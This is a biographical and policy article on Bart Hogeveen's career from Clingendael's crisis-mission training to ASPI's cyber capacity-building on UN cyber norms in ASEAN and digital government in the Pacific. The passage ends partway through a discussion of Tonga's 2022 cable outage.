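# Bart Hogeveen: career and work on cyber and technology policy

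## From Dutch government and Clingendael to ASPI, up to 2018

Bart Hogeveen is a Dutch security policy specialist at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank set up by the Australian Government in 2001. He writes about cyber diplomacy, how states help one another develop cyber policy and, more recently, hybrid threats, which are hostile state actions short of open war, such as cyber intrusions, sabotage and disinformation. His latest published title is Senior Fellow and Director Europe, according to the author note in his *The EU-Australia security and defence agreement* (ASPI, March 2026). Before joining ASPI, he worked for the Dutch government and for NATO and EU missions, then trained civilians for such missions at the Clingendael Institute in The Hague.

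### The Dutch years

The public record of this first career is thin. Most of it fits in one sentence, which the Australian Institute of International Affairs published in *Bart Hogeveen* (2018), an author page dated 11 December 2018. It lists the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the "Department of Defence" and "a number of NATO and EU missions" as former workplaces. (The Dutch ministry is a Ministry of Defence; "Department" is the Australian name. The sentence reads most naturally as a list of two Dutch employers, with an Australian editor's word for the second.)

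His published profiles do not list dates for either ministry, job titles, mission countries, or a degree or university. It is therefore unclear what his mission work involved. NATO and EU missions range from large military operations to small teams of police advisers, and a Dutch official could have joined one as a planner, a political adviser or a trainer.

Hogeveen's time at Clingendael is better documented, though little of the record concerns research. Clingendael Spectator, the institute's magazine, lists him as Training and Research Fellow until 2017. It gives no starting date, but he was there by late 2015, when Clingendael's *First conference of civilian and police trainers for crisis management missions* (2015) named him as the contact for two forthcoming courses. His profiles mention no publication from those years, and his earliest article on the Australian website Open Forum,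 about internet governance in the South Pacific, dates from September 2018.

### Training civilians for crisis missions

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Netherlands Institute of International Relations Clingendael* describes Clingendael as "the leading Dutch think tank and diplomatic academy on international affairs". The think tank publishes research, while the academy teaches diplomats, officials and others who are about to work abroad. It was the academy's courses that listed Hogeveen as the contact.

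Those courses prepared people for crisis management missions, which the EU, the UN, the African Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) send to countries in or near conflict. Many of the staff are civilians and police officers who monitor, mentor and advise. One EU mission in the region where Hogeveen later worked was the Aceh Monitoring Mission in Indonesia (2005–2006). He cites it in his 2026 paper as evidence that the EU can deploy well beyond Europe.

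Each European government trains its own staff for this work, but the staff end up in the same teams. ENTRi (Europe's New Training Initiative for Civilian Crisis Management), an EU-funded consortium of training institutes, tried to address this. It began in 2011 with Clingendael among its founding partners and had 14 members by 2015. The Egmont Institute's *ENTRi* describes its job as both delivering and harmonising training for civilian mission staff. A consortium can harmonise training in a way that one school can't. If a Dutch and an Italian legal adviser have taken equivalent courses, their head of mission knows roughly what both have learned.

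By its closing years, ENTRi (2019) had produced a set of courses, a system for certifying courses, and four editions of a handbook, *In Control*. The European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management, which reissued the handbook online (2024), describes seven chapters that follow a deployment from its context and preparation, through life and work in the mission, to the return home, including how to settle back into a job and a private life.

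The two courses of December 2015 were a specialisation course in negotiation and mediation and pre-deployment training for the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara. Clingendael ran the Sahel training with the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank. Being the contact for a course shows that Hogeveen helped organise it. It doesn't show that he designed the curriculum or taught, though a "Training Fellow" may well have done both.

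In November 2015, Clingendael reported on a conference that its academy had organised with ENTRi and a parallel EU program for police. The academy called it the first joint conference of European institutions that train mission staff. Participants agreed that civilians and police officers still mostly prepared separately and within their own countries. Both groups arrived with fixed ideas about each other's roles and mandates, which hurt teamwork in the field. As remedies, participants discussed mixed classes, mixed teams of trainers, courses for trainers and joint live exercises. They also saw plenty of room for e-learning as a supplement to classroom teaching. The main difficulty with it was how to teach soft skills such as mentoring, advising and cross-cultural understanding online.

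In one undated five-day course, Clingendael taught members of a Dutch pool of civilian experts alongside members of the European police program, using themed workshops and intensive skills practice. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs had asked Clingendael to design an earlier course, the first for the Dutch pool alone, because of the academy's experience in ENTRi. Clingendael does not name the trainers for either course, so neither can be credited to Hogeveen personally.

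### ASPI and its funders

Hogeveen next joined ASPI, which its *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes as a company wholly owned by the Australian Government. The Minister for Defence appoints the think tank's governing council, which includes a nominee of the Leader of the Opposition to guard against partisanship. Under its charter, ASPI is to give ministers advice on defence and strategy from outside their own departments, inform the public and develop expertise in the field.

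ASPI has always relied on Defence funding, though this has become a smaller share of its budget. According to ASPI's *Annual Report 2018–2019* (2019), the Department of Defence had agreed to pay A$4 million a year until mid-2023, which made up 43% of the institute's budget in 2018–19. Other government bodies paid for particular programs or projects, and companies including Microsoft, Google, Telstra, Lockheed Martin and Thales sponsored the institute.

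Six years later ASPI's core grant for its Canberra office was still A$4 million, but revenue had grown to A$14.3 million, so the grant's share had fallen to 28%. Defence paid another A$2.5 million for an office in Washington, and federal agencies paid nearly A$3 million for projects, events and partnerships, which brought the federal government's share of revenue to about two-thirds. Overseas governments and the European Commission supplied 10%, including a small project grant from the Dutch foreign ministry.

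ASPI argues that having many funders protects its independence. This is partly right, since no single project sponsor could force the institute to close by withdrawing. But project money also ties the work to what sponsors want to fund, especially for overseas training programs, which need a donor before they can start. The funding mix may change again. In a 2024 review of federal funding for strategic policy research, Peter Varghese, a former head of Australia's foreign ministry, recommended that from 2027 think tanks such as ASPI compete for grants instead of receiving direct operational funding. The government also accepted his recommendation to stop paying for the Washington office.

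### The cyber centre and its vocabulary

Hogeveen worked in ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre (ICPC), whose work continues as the Cyber, Technology and Security program. The ICPC did two fairly separate kinds of work. Its researchers wrote reports based on original data, the best-known of which were about China. One mapped the "re-education" camps in Xinjiang, another traced Chinese military scientists who worked at foreign universities, and a third followed the overseas reach of Chinese technology companies. A capacity-building team ran workshops, training programs and large exercises for governments and companies, in Australia and abroad. Hogeveen worked mainly in capacity-building, and his work was quieter and closer to diplomacy than ASPI's contested China research.

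*Cyber capacity building* means helping governments develop the policies, skills and institutions they need for cybersecurity and cyber diplomacy. The work ranges from drafting a national strategy to preparing a diplomat for a UN negotiation. *Bart Hogeveen*, a later speaker profile from Development Asia, describes ASPI's version as support for national cybersecurity strategies, stronger information technology capabilities in developing countries, and better regional mechanisms for stability in cyberspace.

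In cyber policy, a *norm* is a shared expectation of how states should behave that carries political weight but no legal force. The UN's eleven voluntary cyber norms come from a report that a small UN group of government experts completed in 2015. One is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace. Applying this norm can require capacity building, because a government can accept it in full and still have nobody able to detect an attack passing through its networks, or no official with the authority to stop it.

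A *confidence-building measure* is a practical step that lowers the risk of states misreading one another. The standard example is a list of contacts. If an intrusion seems to come from a neighbouring country, an official can call a named counterpart there and ask about it before ministers assume the worst. Such a measure can work between governments that disagree about the norms, because it only requires someone to answer the call.

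ASPI also convenes *Track 1.5* talks, which bring together officials and outside experts. Officials can use them to try out ideas without committing their governments. (Track 1 is formal diplomacy between governments, and Track 2 is talks among non-officials.) The ICPC held regular Track 1.5 talks on cyber issues with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Senior Australian and US delegations attended the round in San Francisco in early 2019.

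### The move to Australia

Hogeveen moved from Clingendael to ASPI in or around 2017. His Clingendael post ended in 2017, and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), an international platform for cyber capacity building, dates his work on cyber and digital government in the Pacific from the same year. These dates are consistent with a direct move from The Hague to Canberra, but the GFCE does not say who employed him when the Pacific work began, and no profile gives the month he joined ASPI.

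His first known title there was analyst, which Clingendael Spectator gives for him after the move. By December 2018 the Australian Institute of International Affairs was describing him as in charge of the ICPC's capacity-building programs. This may have been a description of his duties rather than a promotion, because ASPI's staff chart of 30 June 2019 still lists him as one of three analysts, below the centre's head, Fergus Hanson, and its deputy head, Danielle Cave. He later received the title Head of Cyber Capacity Building.

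As part of the centre's research, he also wrote a paper with Hanson and Tom Uren, another analyst there, for the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent body developing proposals for rules on state conduct. They proposed definitions of "offensive cyber operations" and "cyber weapons", and suggested practical ways to limit the spread of offensive capabilities. Shared definitions matter because governments can hardly agree to restrain something that each defines differently. The commission invited Uren to present the findings at a meeting in Bratislava. ASPI does not record whether the commission adopted any of them.

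Hogeveen discussed his part of the work in Australian Outlook's *Cyber Security*, a podcast episode from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He described Australia's role in helping other governments with cybersecurity at the national, regional and international levels, and argued that keeping the internet free and open requires government, industry and civil society to coordinate their efforts. According to the episode, states had written doctrine for fighting in cyberspace, the United States and China had the most advanced capabilities, private companies were among the targets, and growing competition between states had made an international regime harder to build.

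The podcast's published summary doesn't cover Hogeveen's earlier career, so how far his work as a trainer at Clingendael shaped his work as an analyst at ASPI can only be inferred. The method looks similar. In both jobs, working professionals attended short courses and workshops funded by governments or the EU. The ICPC's program on the UN cyber norms in Southeast Asia, which began in early 2019 with Australian and British funding, followed this pattern. The trainers' 2015 complaint that people who must cooperate in a crisis prepare separately and misjudge each other's roles applies equally to the diplomats, police and network engineers who handle a serious cyber incident.

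ENTRi prepared people whom European governments were sending abroad temporarily, whereas ASPI's overseas courses were for officials who would stay in their own ministries and had to make policy there. Even a good course was of little use to these officials unless their institutions changed too. There is no mention of cyber policy in the published record of Hogeveen's Dutch years, and no explanation in his profiles of how he came to the subject.

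## Helping Southeast Asian states apply the UN cyber norms, 2018–2022

Hogeveen's main project at ASPI was a program to help Southeast Asian governments apply the UN's eleven cyber norms. He had argued for such work in *Promoting stability in ASEAN's cyberspace*, an article published in Clingendael Spectator in August 2018, about five months before the program began. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which then had ten member states, had been discussing norms and confidence-building measures for years without adopting either.

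### Why ASEAN had stalled

Officials cited by Hogeveen say the ASEAN Regional Forum, which includes China, Russia, the United States and the EU as well as the ASEAN states, nearly agreed on a set of cyber confidence-building measures in the early 2010s. The OSCE, whose 57 members include Russia and the United States, had adopted 16 such measures by 2016.

Hogeveen gave three reasons why ASEAN had not followed. First, he wrote that Indonesia was the only member to have sat on the UN expert groups that drafted the norms. He overlooked Malaysia, which had an expert on the 2015 group. Second, the groups had written mainly with international conflict in mind, which may not have been what worried Southeast Asian governments. Third, most of these governments felt too inexperienced in the subject to take part in international debates with confidence.

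He then identified seven sources of instability from the 2017 profiles of the ten ASEAN states in ASPI's *Cyber Maturity in the Asia-Pacific Region*, an annual index of national cyber capabilities. Governments were using speech laws against political opponents as well as against hoaxes and extremism, while a fast-growing online public was likely to want more openness. States were competing for the same foreign investment in their digital economies. Connectivity ranged from 86% in places such as Singapore and Brunei to 26% in Laos and Myanmar. Some armed forces had openly built cyber capabilities, while Myanmar and Vietnam disclosed nothing and were suspected of using military tools at home. The last two items, on cybercrime policing and the technical teams that respond to incidents, mostly describe improvements rather than sources of instability.

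Hogeveen feared that larger powers would use these divisions to win ASEAN states over to their side. Many of these states were already drawn to China's idea of *cyber sovereignty*, under which a state may restrict the internet within its borders to protect national security.

Some regional experts had told Hogeveen that promoting norms in ASEAN was like flogging a dead horse. He answered "that it's not and that it can't be", because ASEAN governments needed stability to profit from the digital economy. That gave them a reason to want an agreement, but it didn't show that they would reach one. He proposed that ASEAN states work out how the UN recommendations applied to their own concerns and then join the global debate. He also wanted them to discuss how ASEAN's principle of non-interference fits with a free and open internet. To help them, he wanted many more officials, researchers and civil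 society groups working on the subject.

In 2017, ASEAN's cybersecurity ministers only noted the UN recommendations. In September 2018 they subscribed "in principle" to all eleven norms, which made ASEAN the first regional organisation to do so, according to its cybersecurity strategy for 2021–2025 (ASEAN, 2023). The decision was not binding, but the ministers also agreed to focus on helping one another put the norms into practice. RSIS (2018), a school of international studies in Singapore, published a commentary urging Singapore and ASEAN to start at once rather than wait for the stalled UN talks to resume.

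### The UN talks

Russia had raised cyber security at the UN in the late 1990s, and from 2004 a series of small Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) met in private. *UN Norms*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, traces their results. The first GGE failed because of US opposition, and the second agreed on a brief program of work in 2010. The 2013 group expanded on this and accepted that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. The 2015 group wrote the eleven norms, which the General Assembly endorsed by consensus.

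The next group broke down in 2017. Its members could not agree on how the law on the use of force and the law of armed conflict apply to cyber operations, or on whether a state may take countermeasures against an attack that falls short of force. In late 2018 the United States and Russia proposed competing resolutions, and the General Assembly passed both. One set up a sixth GGE, with 25 experts, and the other an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any member state could join. According to ENSURED's *Regulating Cyberspace*, the two groups worked in parallel on similar issues from 2019 to 2021.

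The OEWG was an opportunity for ASEAN states because all of them could now take part. It also had a mandate to revisit what earlier groups had agreed. Hogeveen pointed out in Open Forum's *An agenda for Australia's lead cyber negotiator* (2019) that the United States, EU members and Australia wanted the opposite, to build on the existing consensus.

He expected other countries to do the bridge-building, because the US and Russian negotiators had been negotiating for over 15 years and risked confusing national positions with personal feelings. Australia had a seat on the new GGE, and he thought the region would look to it, Singapore and Indonesia for representation. He urged Australia's negotiator to form views on further rules for war and for hostile acts just below the threshold of force. He also urged her to accommodate Southeast Asian demands for sovereignty without giving up the free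 and open internet, and to look after Pacific states that feared cybercrime and espionage.

Both groups succeeded, against many expectations. On 12 March 2021 the OEWG adopted a report that reaffirmed the 2015 framework. In *Six years in the making* (2021), published on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, Hogeveen called this an accomplishment in itself but described widespread dissatisfaction. Iran dissociated itself from parts of the text, the United States kept its reservations, and Russia promised to keep pressing for its own proposals, including a binding treaty. States had also removed the section that described their disagreements.

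He particularly valued that the report called on states to invest in carrying out the norms and that it adopted an Australian proposal, prompted by the pandemic, to highlight health care as critical infrastructure. He also predicted that the GGE would reach consensus by its May deadline. It did, and in July the UN Secretary-General forwarded its report, *Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2021).

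### The training program

ASPI's program for ASEAN ran from January 2019 to June 2021, with support from the British foreign ministry and Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT). ASPI's accounts for 2019–20 include A$437,026 from the British ministry for the program (ASPI, 2021). *Supporting the Implementation of the UN Norms of Responsible State Behaviour*, the program's entry in the Cybil Portal's online catalogue of capacity-building projects, lists Hogeveen as the contact. He became Head of Cyber Capacity Building during the program.

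The project's aims corresponded to the obstacles Hogeveen had described in his 2018 article. ASPI would explain the UN process, train key officials and outside experts, and help ASEAN states speak with confidence in regional and global forums. It invited diplomats and staff from cybersecurity agencies, and planned to include the ASEAN Secretariat in the regional workshops, along with selected academics, think-tank researchers and people from industry. It also promised training materials and a report on each country's implementation of the norms.

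ASPI planned three regional workshops and five national training courses, according to a draft calendar in a flyer from Cybil Portal's *Responsible state behaviour in cyberspace*. The first workshop was to be in Kuala Lumpur on 11–12 June 2019 and the last in June 2020, with the training courses held between August 2019 and April 2020.

How much of this took place is only partly clear. ASPI later confirmed that it had held regional workshops and training between 2019 and 2021. In a 2020 submission to the UN-backed Internet Governance Forum (IGF), Hogeveen described the project as under way and said it included training, awareness materials and country reports. Neither account gives the number of events, the host countries or what the participants learned. The program finished a year after the last event on the draft calendar, probably because of the pandemic. The pandemic also disrupted the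 UN talks, delaying the OEWG's final session from July 2020 to March 2021.

The program also suited its funders' diplomacy. One of Australia's key positions was that states should concentrate on carrying out what they had already agreed, according to the invitation to ASPI's *UN Cyber Negotiations*, a webinar Hogeveen held with the Australian negotiator Johanna Weaver. Officials who know the existing norms well are more likely to defend them than to reopen them. In the agenda for DFAT's *UN Cyber Process Public Consultations* (2020), Hogeveen was to speak on norms in the Indo-Pacific right after a DFAT official introduced proposals for a survey of national implementation.

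None of this makes the training propaganda. Hogeveen warned in the IGF submission that capacity building was increasingly subject to competition over "ideological influence" and the interpretation of norms, and suggested that states might need to agree on how to do it responsibly. He did not discuss how this applied to ASPI's own program.

ASPI was one of several organisations providing this training. The Swiss foundation ICT4Peace had already scheduled its *2nd ASEAN Cyber Norms Workshop* for June 2018 in Singapore, with sessions on carrying out the 2015 norms. According to Cybil Portal, Singapore and the UN held their own norms workshop for ASEAN officials in July 2019.

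### The guide and the eleven norms

The program's main publication, ASPI's *The UN norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace*, is a guide for ASEAN governments that came out in March 2022. EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, lists Hogeveen as the guide's author. The first part explains how a government implements the norms. The second gives practical guidance, with examples from the ASEAN region that ASPI gathered from the workshops, training and open sources.

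The guide could add local examples to existing advice. Weaver (2020), in *Submission of Australia's independent expert*, had already commented on all eleven norms, given examples of good practice, and pointed readers to a separate government paper on how Australia applies each norm. But an official in a small ministry in Laos may find a Thai or Malaysian arrangement more useful than an Australian one.

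The UN labels the norms (a) to (k). In brief, states should:

- (a) cooperate to make the use of information and communications technology (ICT) more stable and secure;
- (b) consider all relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to establish who was responsible;
- (c) not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
- (d) help one another act against criminals and terrorists who use ICT;
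- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) take reasonable steps to keep ICT supply chains secure;
- (j) encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly;
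- (k) not harm another state's emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

A government can comply with (f) by holding back, which costs little. Most of the others take staff, laws and money.

Under norm (g), for example, states should "take appropriate measures to protect their critical infrastructure from ICT threats", but the norm does not specify which services are critical or which measures are appropriate. ASEAN later broke the norms down into steps in its own checklist, under five headings: policy, operational, technical, legal and diplomacy. The steps are voluntary, and states can choose those that suit their priorities and means.

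If a government used the checklist to protect its hospitals, its cybersecurity agency would first decide whether health care counts as critical, then set minimum security standards and rules for audits and incident reporting. It would name a lead for the health sector and set up a sectoral response team. Hospital managers would need an emergency contact to call during an attack, and officials would rehearse with them. The state would also need early-warning systems and tools to scan for vulnerabilities.

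Norm (f) concerns a government's own actions against other countries' critical infrastructure, such as hospitals. ASEAN suggests that officials agree with the military and the defence ministry that no organisation with offensive capabilities will damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law. It also suggests independent oversight, for example by a parliamentary committee, and a national interpretation of terms such as "knowingly support" and "damage". The norm has a large gap because it covers only acts "contrary to" a state's obligations under international law, and in 2017 the experts could not agree on how that law applies to cyber operations.

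### Influence on ASEAN's checklist

The evidence that the checklist drew on the guide is weak, although the two have the same audience and purpose. In the checklist, which Singapore and Malaysia introduced in October 2024 and ASEAN published in February 2025, member states thank the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The notes to the first six norms cite UNIDIR research and UN reports, but not ASPI. The shared norm-by-norm layout isn't evidence of borrowing either, because Weaver had used it in 2020.

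ASPI had opportunities to influence the checklist. It had trained officials from the region, and it held a dialogue with civil society groups in August 2024, two months before the launch. But ASPI's writers do not claim credit. The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* describes Malaysia and Singapore as the checklist's champions. In The Strategist's *Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda* (2025), Hogeveen and his colleague Gatra Priyandita credited Singapore with leading a similar UN checklist.

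There is better evidence that people used the guide as a reference. ASPI had written it partly as a contribution to the UN and ASEAN working groups, and it evidently reached the UN, whose disarmament office hosts a copy on its website, though hosting isn't endorsement. *How ASEAN's Cybersecurity Push Could Protect People and Economies* (Faizal, 2024) links to that copy when discussing the norms. RUSI's *New Ways to Frame Responsible Cyber Behaviour Beyond the UN* (2025) takes its chart of the norms from the guide, and *Global Cyber Norms Subsidiarity (UN GGE and UN OEWG) within ASEAN's Body* (Cloramidine and Wibisono, 2024), an Indonesian journal article, cites it for the list of eleven norms. These uses show that the guide was a handy explanation of the norms, but not that any government changed a policy because of it.

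### Too narrow, and without consequences

Later work from ASPI questioned how much the norms could help the region. *Responsible cyber behaviour in the Indo-Pacific*, a study by ASPI and RUSI (Priyandita and Hurel, 2025), examined how Cambodia, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Taiwan understand responsibility in cyberspace. According to a summary of the findings in The Strategist, *To regulate cyber behaviour, listen to Indo-Pacific voices*, the UN framework deals with high-stakes threats to international peace and neglects how governments behave at home. Most of the countries cared more about development, connectivity and the freedom to choose their partners. In pursuing these priorities, many over-regulated or came to rely on surveillance technology.

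Hogeveen had anticipated part of this criticism in 2018, when he wrote that the UN's focus on conflict might not fit the region. The criticism applies more strongly to the UN debate than to the norms themselves, since norms (e) and (g) concern a state's conduct at home. Priyandita and Hurel want additional standards for states' internal responsibilities, grounded in the existing UN framework.

A harder objection is that nothing happens to a state that breaks the norms. Priyandita (2026), in *After the Checklist*, calls ASEAN's tool useful but warns that it could become an annual box-ticking exercise. He proposes *collective attribution*, a shared ability to establish who was behind an attack. ASEAN states would begin by pooling forensic skills and agreeing on standards of evidence. Willing members could then attribute attacks by criminals and proxies, at first in private, and leave accusations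 against states for much later.

Priyandita accepts that ASEAN is unlikely to condemn a state by consensus soon. The UN talks had shown strong resistance to holding states more accountable. Priyandita and Hogeveen reported in 2025 that China had sidelined proposals to do so, and that the final OEWG report omitted a draft paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies operating from their territory.

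*Fostering Cyber Accountability in Southeast Asia* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, distinguishes penalties such as sanctions from "positive" accountability, which means helping and encouraging states to meet their commitments. On that view, training like ASPI's already contributes to accountability. However, it does little to stop a government that understands the norms and breaks them anyway.

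The two approaches overlap in the checklist. Under norm (b), ASEAN suggests that each state adopt a framework for attribution, with questions such as whether an incident can be attributed and whether naming the culprit would serve the national interest. Priyandita's proposal would extend this from single states to groups of states. Many of those states are still at an early stage. In July 2026, UNIDIR held a three-day workshop in Bangkok to help Thai officials turn the norms into national policy, after similar courses in Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and the Philippines (UNIDIR 2026).

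## Digital government and internet resilience in the Pacific, 2017–2022

Alongside the norms program in Southeast Asia, Hogeveen worked on a more basic problem in the Pacific islands, where undersea cables were bringing fast internet to some countries for the first time, but it was far from certain that residents would gain much. He wrote two articles on the subject, helped run an assessment of digital government in six Pacific countries, and helped plan a regional hub to coordinate cyber aid.

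### Access without benefits

Hogeveen's 2018 article in The Strategist, *The changing dynamics of internet governance in the South Pacific*, starts with the World Bank's conclusion in its *World Development Report* for 2016 that digital technologies had spread rapidly in much of the world but the wider social and economic benefits had lagged behind. Hogeveen thought the same was true of the South Pacific. As evidence, he noted that Pacific island states were in the bottom half of both the UN's human development index and ASPI's cyber maturity index. Vanuatu, for example, ranked 134th for human development and scored 34.2 out of 100 for cyber maturity.

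These figures don't quite support the claim that benefits lagged behind access. They show that countries with low human development also had weak cyber capabilities, which is to be expected. He would have needed an example of a country where many people could get online but few benefited from it.

Better evidence came later from the Pacific Region Infrastructure Facility (PRIF), which coordinates infrastructure aid for donors including Australia, the EU and the World Bank. Its *Regional Interventions to Strengthen Digital Readiness and Resilience in Pacific Island Countries* (2026) found that about 18% of Pacific Islanders had no local connection, while 59% did not use the mobile connection available to them. Non-use is therefore now a larger gap than lack of a connection, much as Hogeveen had suggested. The percentages alone don't show whether people stay offline because of price, lack of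 skills or lack of interest.

A regional internet governance forum, which Vanuatu hosted for more than 300 people in August 2018, prompted his article. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's original designers and then at Google, spoke there about connectivity in developing regions. Hogeveen added that having a cable mattered less than having a business case for it. He wrote that this was difficult in the islands because they had challenging geography, few customers and few people to maintain modern systems, and because their communities were hesitant to use online health care, education and other services.

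The second half of the article is about who should run the internet. At forums like the one in Vanuatu, governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups seek "rough consensus", or broad agreement without a formal vote. Engineers adopt global internet standards in a similar way. Some governments wanted to give a larger role to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communications technology, where member states make the decisions. They proposed that the ITU set cybersecurity benchmarks, consider a treaty on behaviour in cyberspace and lead international internet policy.

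Hogeveen reported that many people thought the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) was unsuited to govern the internet, because private companies, researchers and volunteers had done so much to develop it. But voting in the ITU seemed to favour supporters of a state-centred approach. At the forum, Samoa's deputy communications minister called for vigilant government control of online content to protect local culture, religion and social cohesion. Hogeveen concluded that Australia and its partners must either invest more people, money and political effort or "brace for a new era of state-centric internet governance", in which the digital divide would also widen.

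Hogeveen's argument is weak where it links investment to governance. He did not explain how aid would change the view of a minister who worries about foreign content's effect on village life. A new cable would bring more of that content, which won't necessarily make the minister worry less.

PRIF counts nearly US$1.2 billion in donor grants for Pacific communications since 2014, more than a third of it for Papua New Guinea. Most of the money went into physical infrastructure, with very little for regulation or technical standards. Hogeveen had asked for both financial and human capital, but the grants provided much less of the latter.

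It is harder to see what Australia has gained politically from its spending. In 2021 the Australian government underwrote the Australian company Telstra's purchase of Digicel, the Pacific's largest telecommunications carrier, because it was concerned that China Telecom might buy the company. According to the Lowy Institute's *Beneath the surface of Pacific digital infrastructure investments*, Papua New Guinea signed a technology cooperation agreement with China in April 2024, and three months later its technology minister toured the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, to look at "smart city" systems. This suggests that a Pacific government can take Australia's money and still turn to China for its digital plans, although buying Chinese equipment doesn't mean that a government wants the ITU to run the internet.

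### Assessing six governments

On 13 September 2018, the day after The Strategist published the article, ASPI and the e-Governance Academy launched a project on digital government in the Pacific. The academy is a non-profit think tank and consultancy that the Estonian government, the UN Development Programme and the Open Society Institute founded in 2002. The idea for the project came from officials of five Pacific countries who attended the academy's conference in Tallinn in May 2017. Australia's Cyber Cooperation Program supported the work, according to DFAT's *e-Governance in the Pacific* (2019).

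The project produced *ICT for development in the Pacific islands* (2020), which covers Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Vanuatu. The e-Governance Academy credits the report to itself and ASPI's cyber centre, without naming an individual author. Cybil Portal's *e-Governance in the Pacific* names Hogeveen as the project contact. That makes him ASPI's representative on the project but doesn't establish how much of the report he wrote, so the findings are best attributed to the two organisations.

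The team began with a baseline study of what each government could already do. It then held a seminar in Tonga for 22 participants from seven countries. In the first half of 2019, experts visited Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu to go through their plans in more detail. Hannes Astok, a director at the academy, spent three months in the region, as the academy recounts in *A sustainable roadmap for digital transformation in the Pacific Islands*. Papua New Guinea and Solomon Islands each received a roadmap with specific recommendations.

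In October 2019 the team presented its findings to officials and donors at a workshop in Canberra. The workshop also covered three problems that all the countries shared: how to offer services through a single website, introduce a national digital identity, and build security into a system from the start.

The depth of the assessment therefore varied. The academy's *Awareness raising of Pacific Island Development Aid Countries* lists no expert missions to Fiji, Samoa or Tonga, so the evidence on those three probably comes more from the baseline study and from what their officials said at the workshops.

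ASPI and the academy defined *e-government* as the use of information and communications technology to improve how government works internally and how it connects with citizens and businesses. They found the foundations in place in all six countries. Broadband networks linked departments, schools and hospitals. Governments had built central data centres, were digitising public registries and putting more information and services online, and were considering digital identities. They had written strategies and had reviewed, or were reviewing, their laws on data sharing, cybersecurity and universal access. But there was "still a lot to be unlocked", according to the report's summary, and citizens with phones were starting to expect more.

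Most of these findings concern what governments had built or written, such as data centres and strategies. They don't show whether people on outer islands can use online services, such as licence renewal, or want to.

Tonga illustrates both the progress and the gap. Its government had a national data centre, housed in a shipping container so that staff could move it in an emergency. In 2019 it began a US$4.65 million program with the World Bank that was to include a digital identity, an updated civil registry and a secure government network. The Bank's evaluators later reviewed the work in *Digital Government Support Project*. Instead of creating a new secure network and government cloud, the project built a platform to connect government systems and upgraded the data centre. It also improved the existing government website rather than building a new one. These changes are consistent with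 the 2020 finding that Tonga already had many of the pieces and next needed to make them work together.

The laws took longer. Tonga's Electronic Transactions Act and Privacy Act date from 2025. Digital Watch describes them as closely linked to digital identity, health records and online commerce. In 2026, PRIF still found a "substantial regulatory bottleneck" across the region.

Vanuatu also launched a whole-of-government digital plan in 2024 to replace separate departmental efforts, according to Digital Watch's *The Vanuatu Digital Transformation Masterplan* (2024). Australia funded the plan, and the ITU provided technical support. Hogeveen had worried about the ITU's ambitions in 2018, but the agency proved a useful partner in development work, which is separate from internet governance.

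Solomon Islands is a less encouraging case. It received a roadmap in 2019 and US$170.7 million in communications grants since 2014, the second-largest total in the region. Biometric Update's *Pacific Island Countries face fragile digital transformation push*, a summary of research by the Carnegie Endowment, still groups it with Tuvalu among the states struggling with isolation, climate risks and scarce resources, behind Fiji, Tonga and Samoa. This suggests that a good plan and large grants may not be enough, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) drew on closed-door meetings with officials and companies, so the grouping is an informed impression and not a measurement.

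### The case for regional approaches

The 2020 report aimed partly to assess whether Pacific states could solve some of these problems together. Drafting a data protection law or running a secure cloud service takes roughly the same expertise in a country of 100,000 people as in one of ten million, but a small country may have only a few people who can do it. If several states share a legal template or a technical standard, each needs fewer specialists.

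Governments may not want to keep identity records and government data in a neighbour's system, because both are close to the core of what a state does. In 2026, PRIF found no consensus on cloud services. Some countries preferred national ones, while others saw benefits in sharing. As a compromise on laws, PRIF proposed that lawyers write regional templates and then help each government adapt them. For digital identity and payments, it proposed further study of where a regional approach would help.

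That is roughly the question ASPI and the academy examined six years earlier. The idea of a regional approach has survived, but donors still overwhelmingly fund projects in single countries. Of the nearly US$1.2 billion in grants, only about US$30.6 million went to projects spanning several countries.

### Tonga loses its cable

In January 2022, the eruption of the Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai volcano cut Tonga off from the rest of the world. Hogeveen drew lessons from this a month later in *What the Tonga disaster tells us about the South Pacific's cyber resilience* (2022), published in The Strategist.

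Tonga's only international link was an 827-kilometre cable to Fiji, which had broken 37 kilometres off the main island. A domestic cable to the outer islands of Ha'apai and Vava'u was probably broken too, near the volcano. At first, Australian and New Zealand air crews had to fly over the islands to assess the damage. Telecommunications companies restored a basic satellite connection within a week, but after a month it met only 12.5% of national demand. The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI, 2022) says Tonga lost digital communication for five weeks and three days, evidently disregarding the limited satellite service.

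An undersea cable breaks somewhere in the world about twice a week, which causes little disruption in most countries because their traffic can take another route. Tonga had no other route, mainly because of the cost. Its cable cost US$28.6 million to lay, or about US$260 for each of Tonga's 110,000 people, and a second would serve the same small market. Repairs were also slow because the nearest crew was in Papua New Guinea and took ten days to arrive. Only one of the world's 50 or 60 cable-laying ships operated near the South Pacific.

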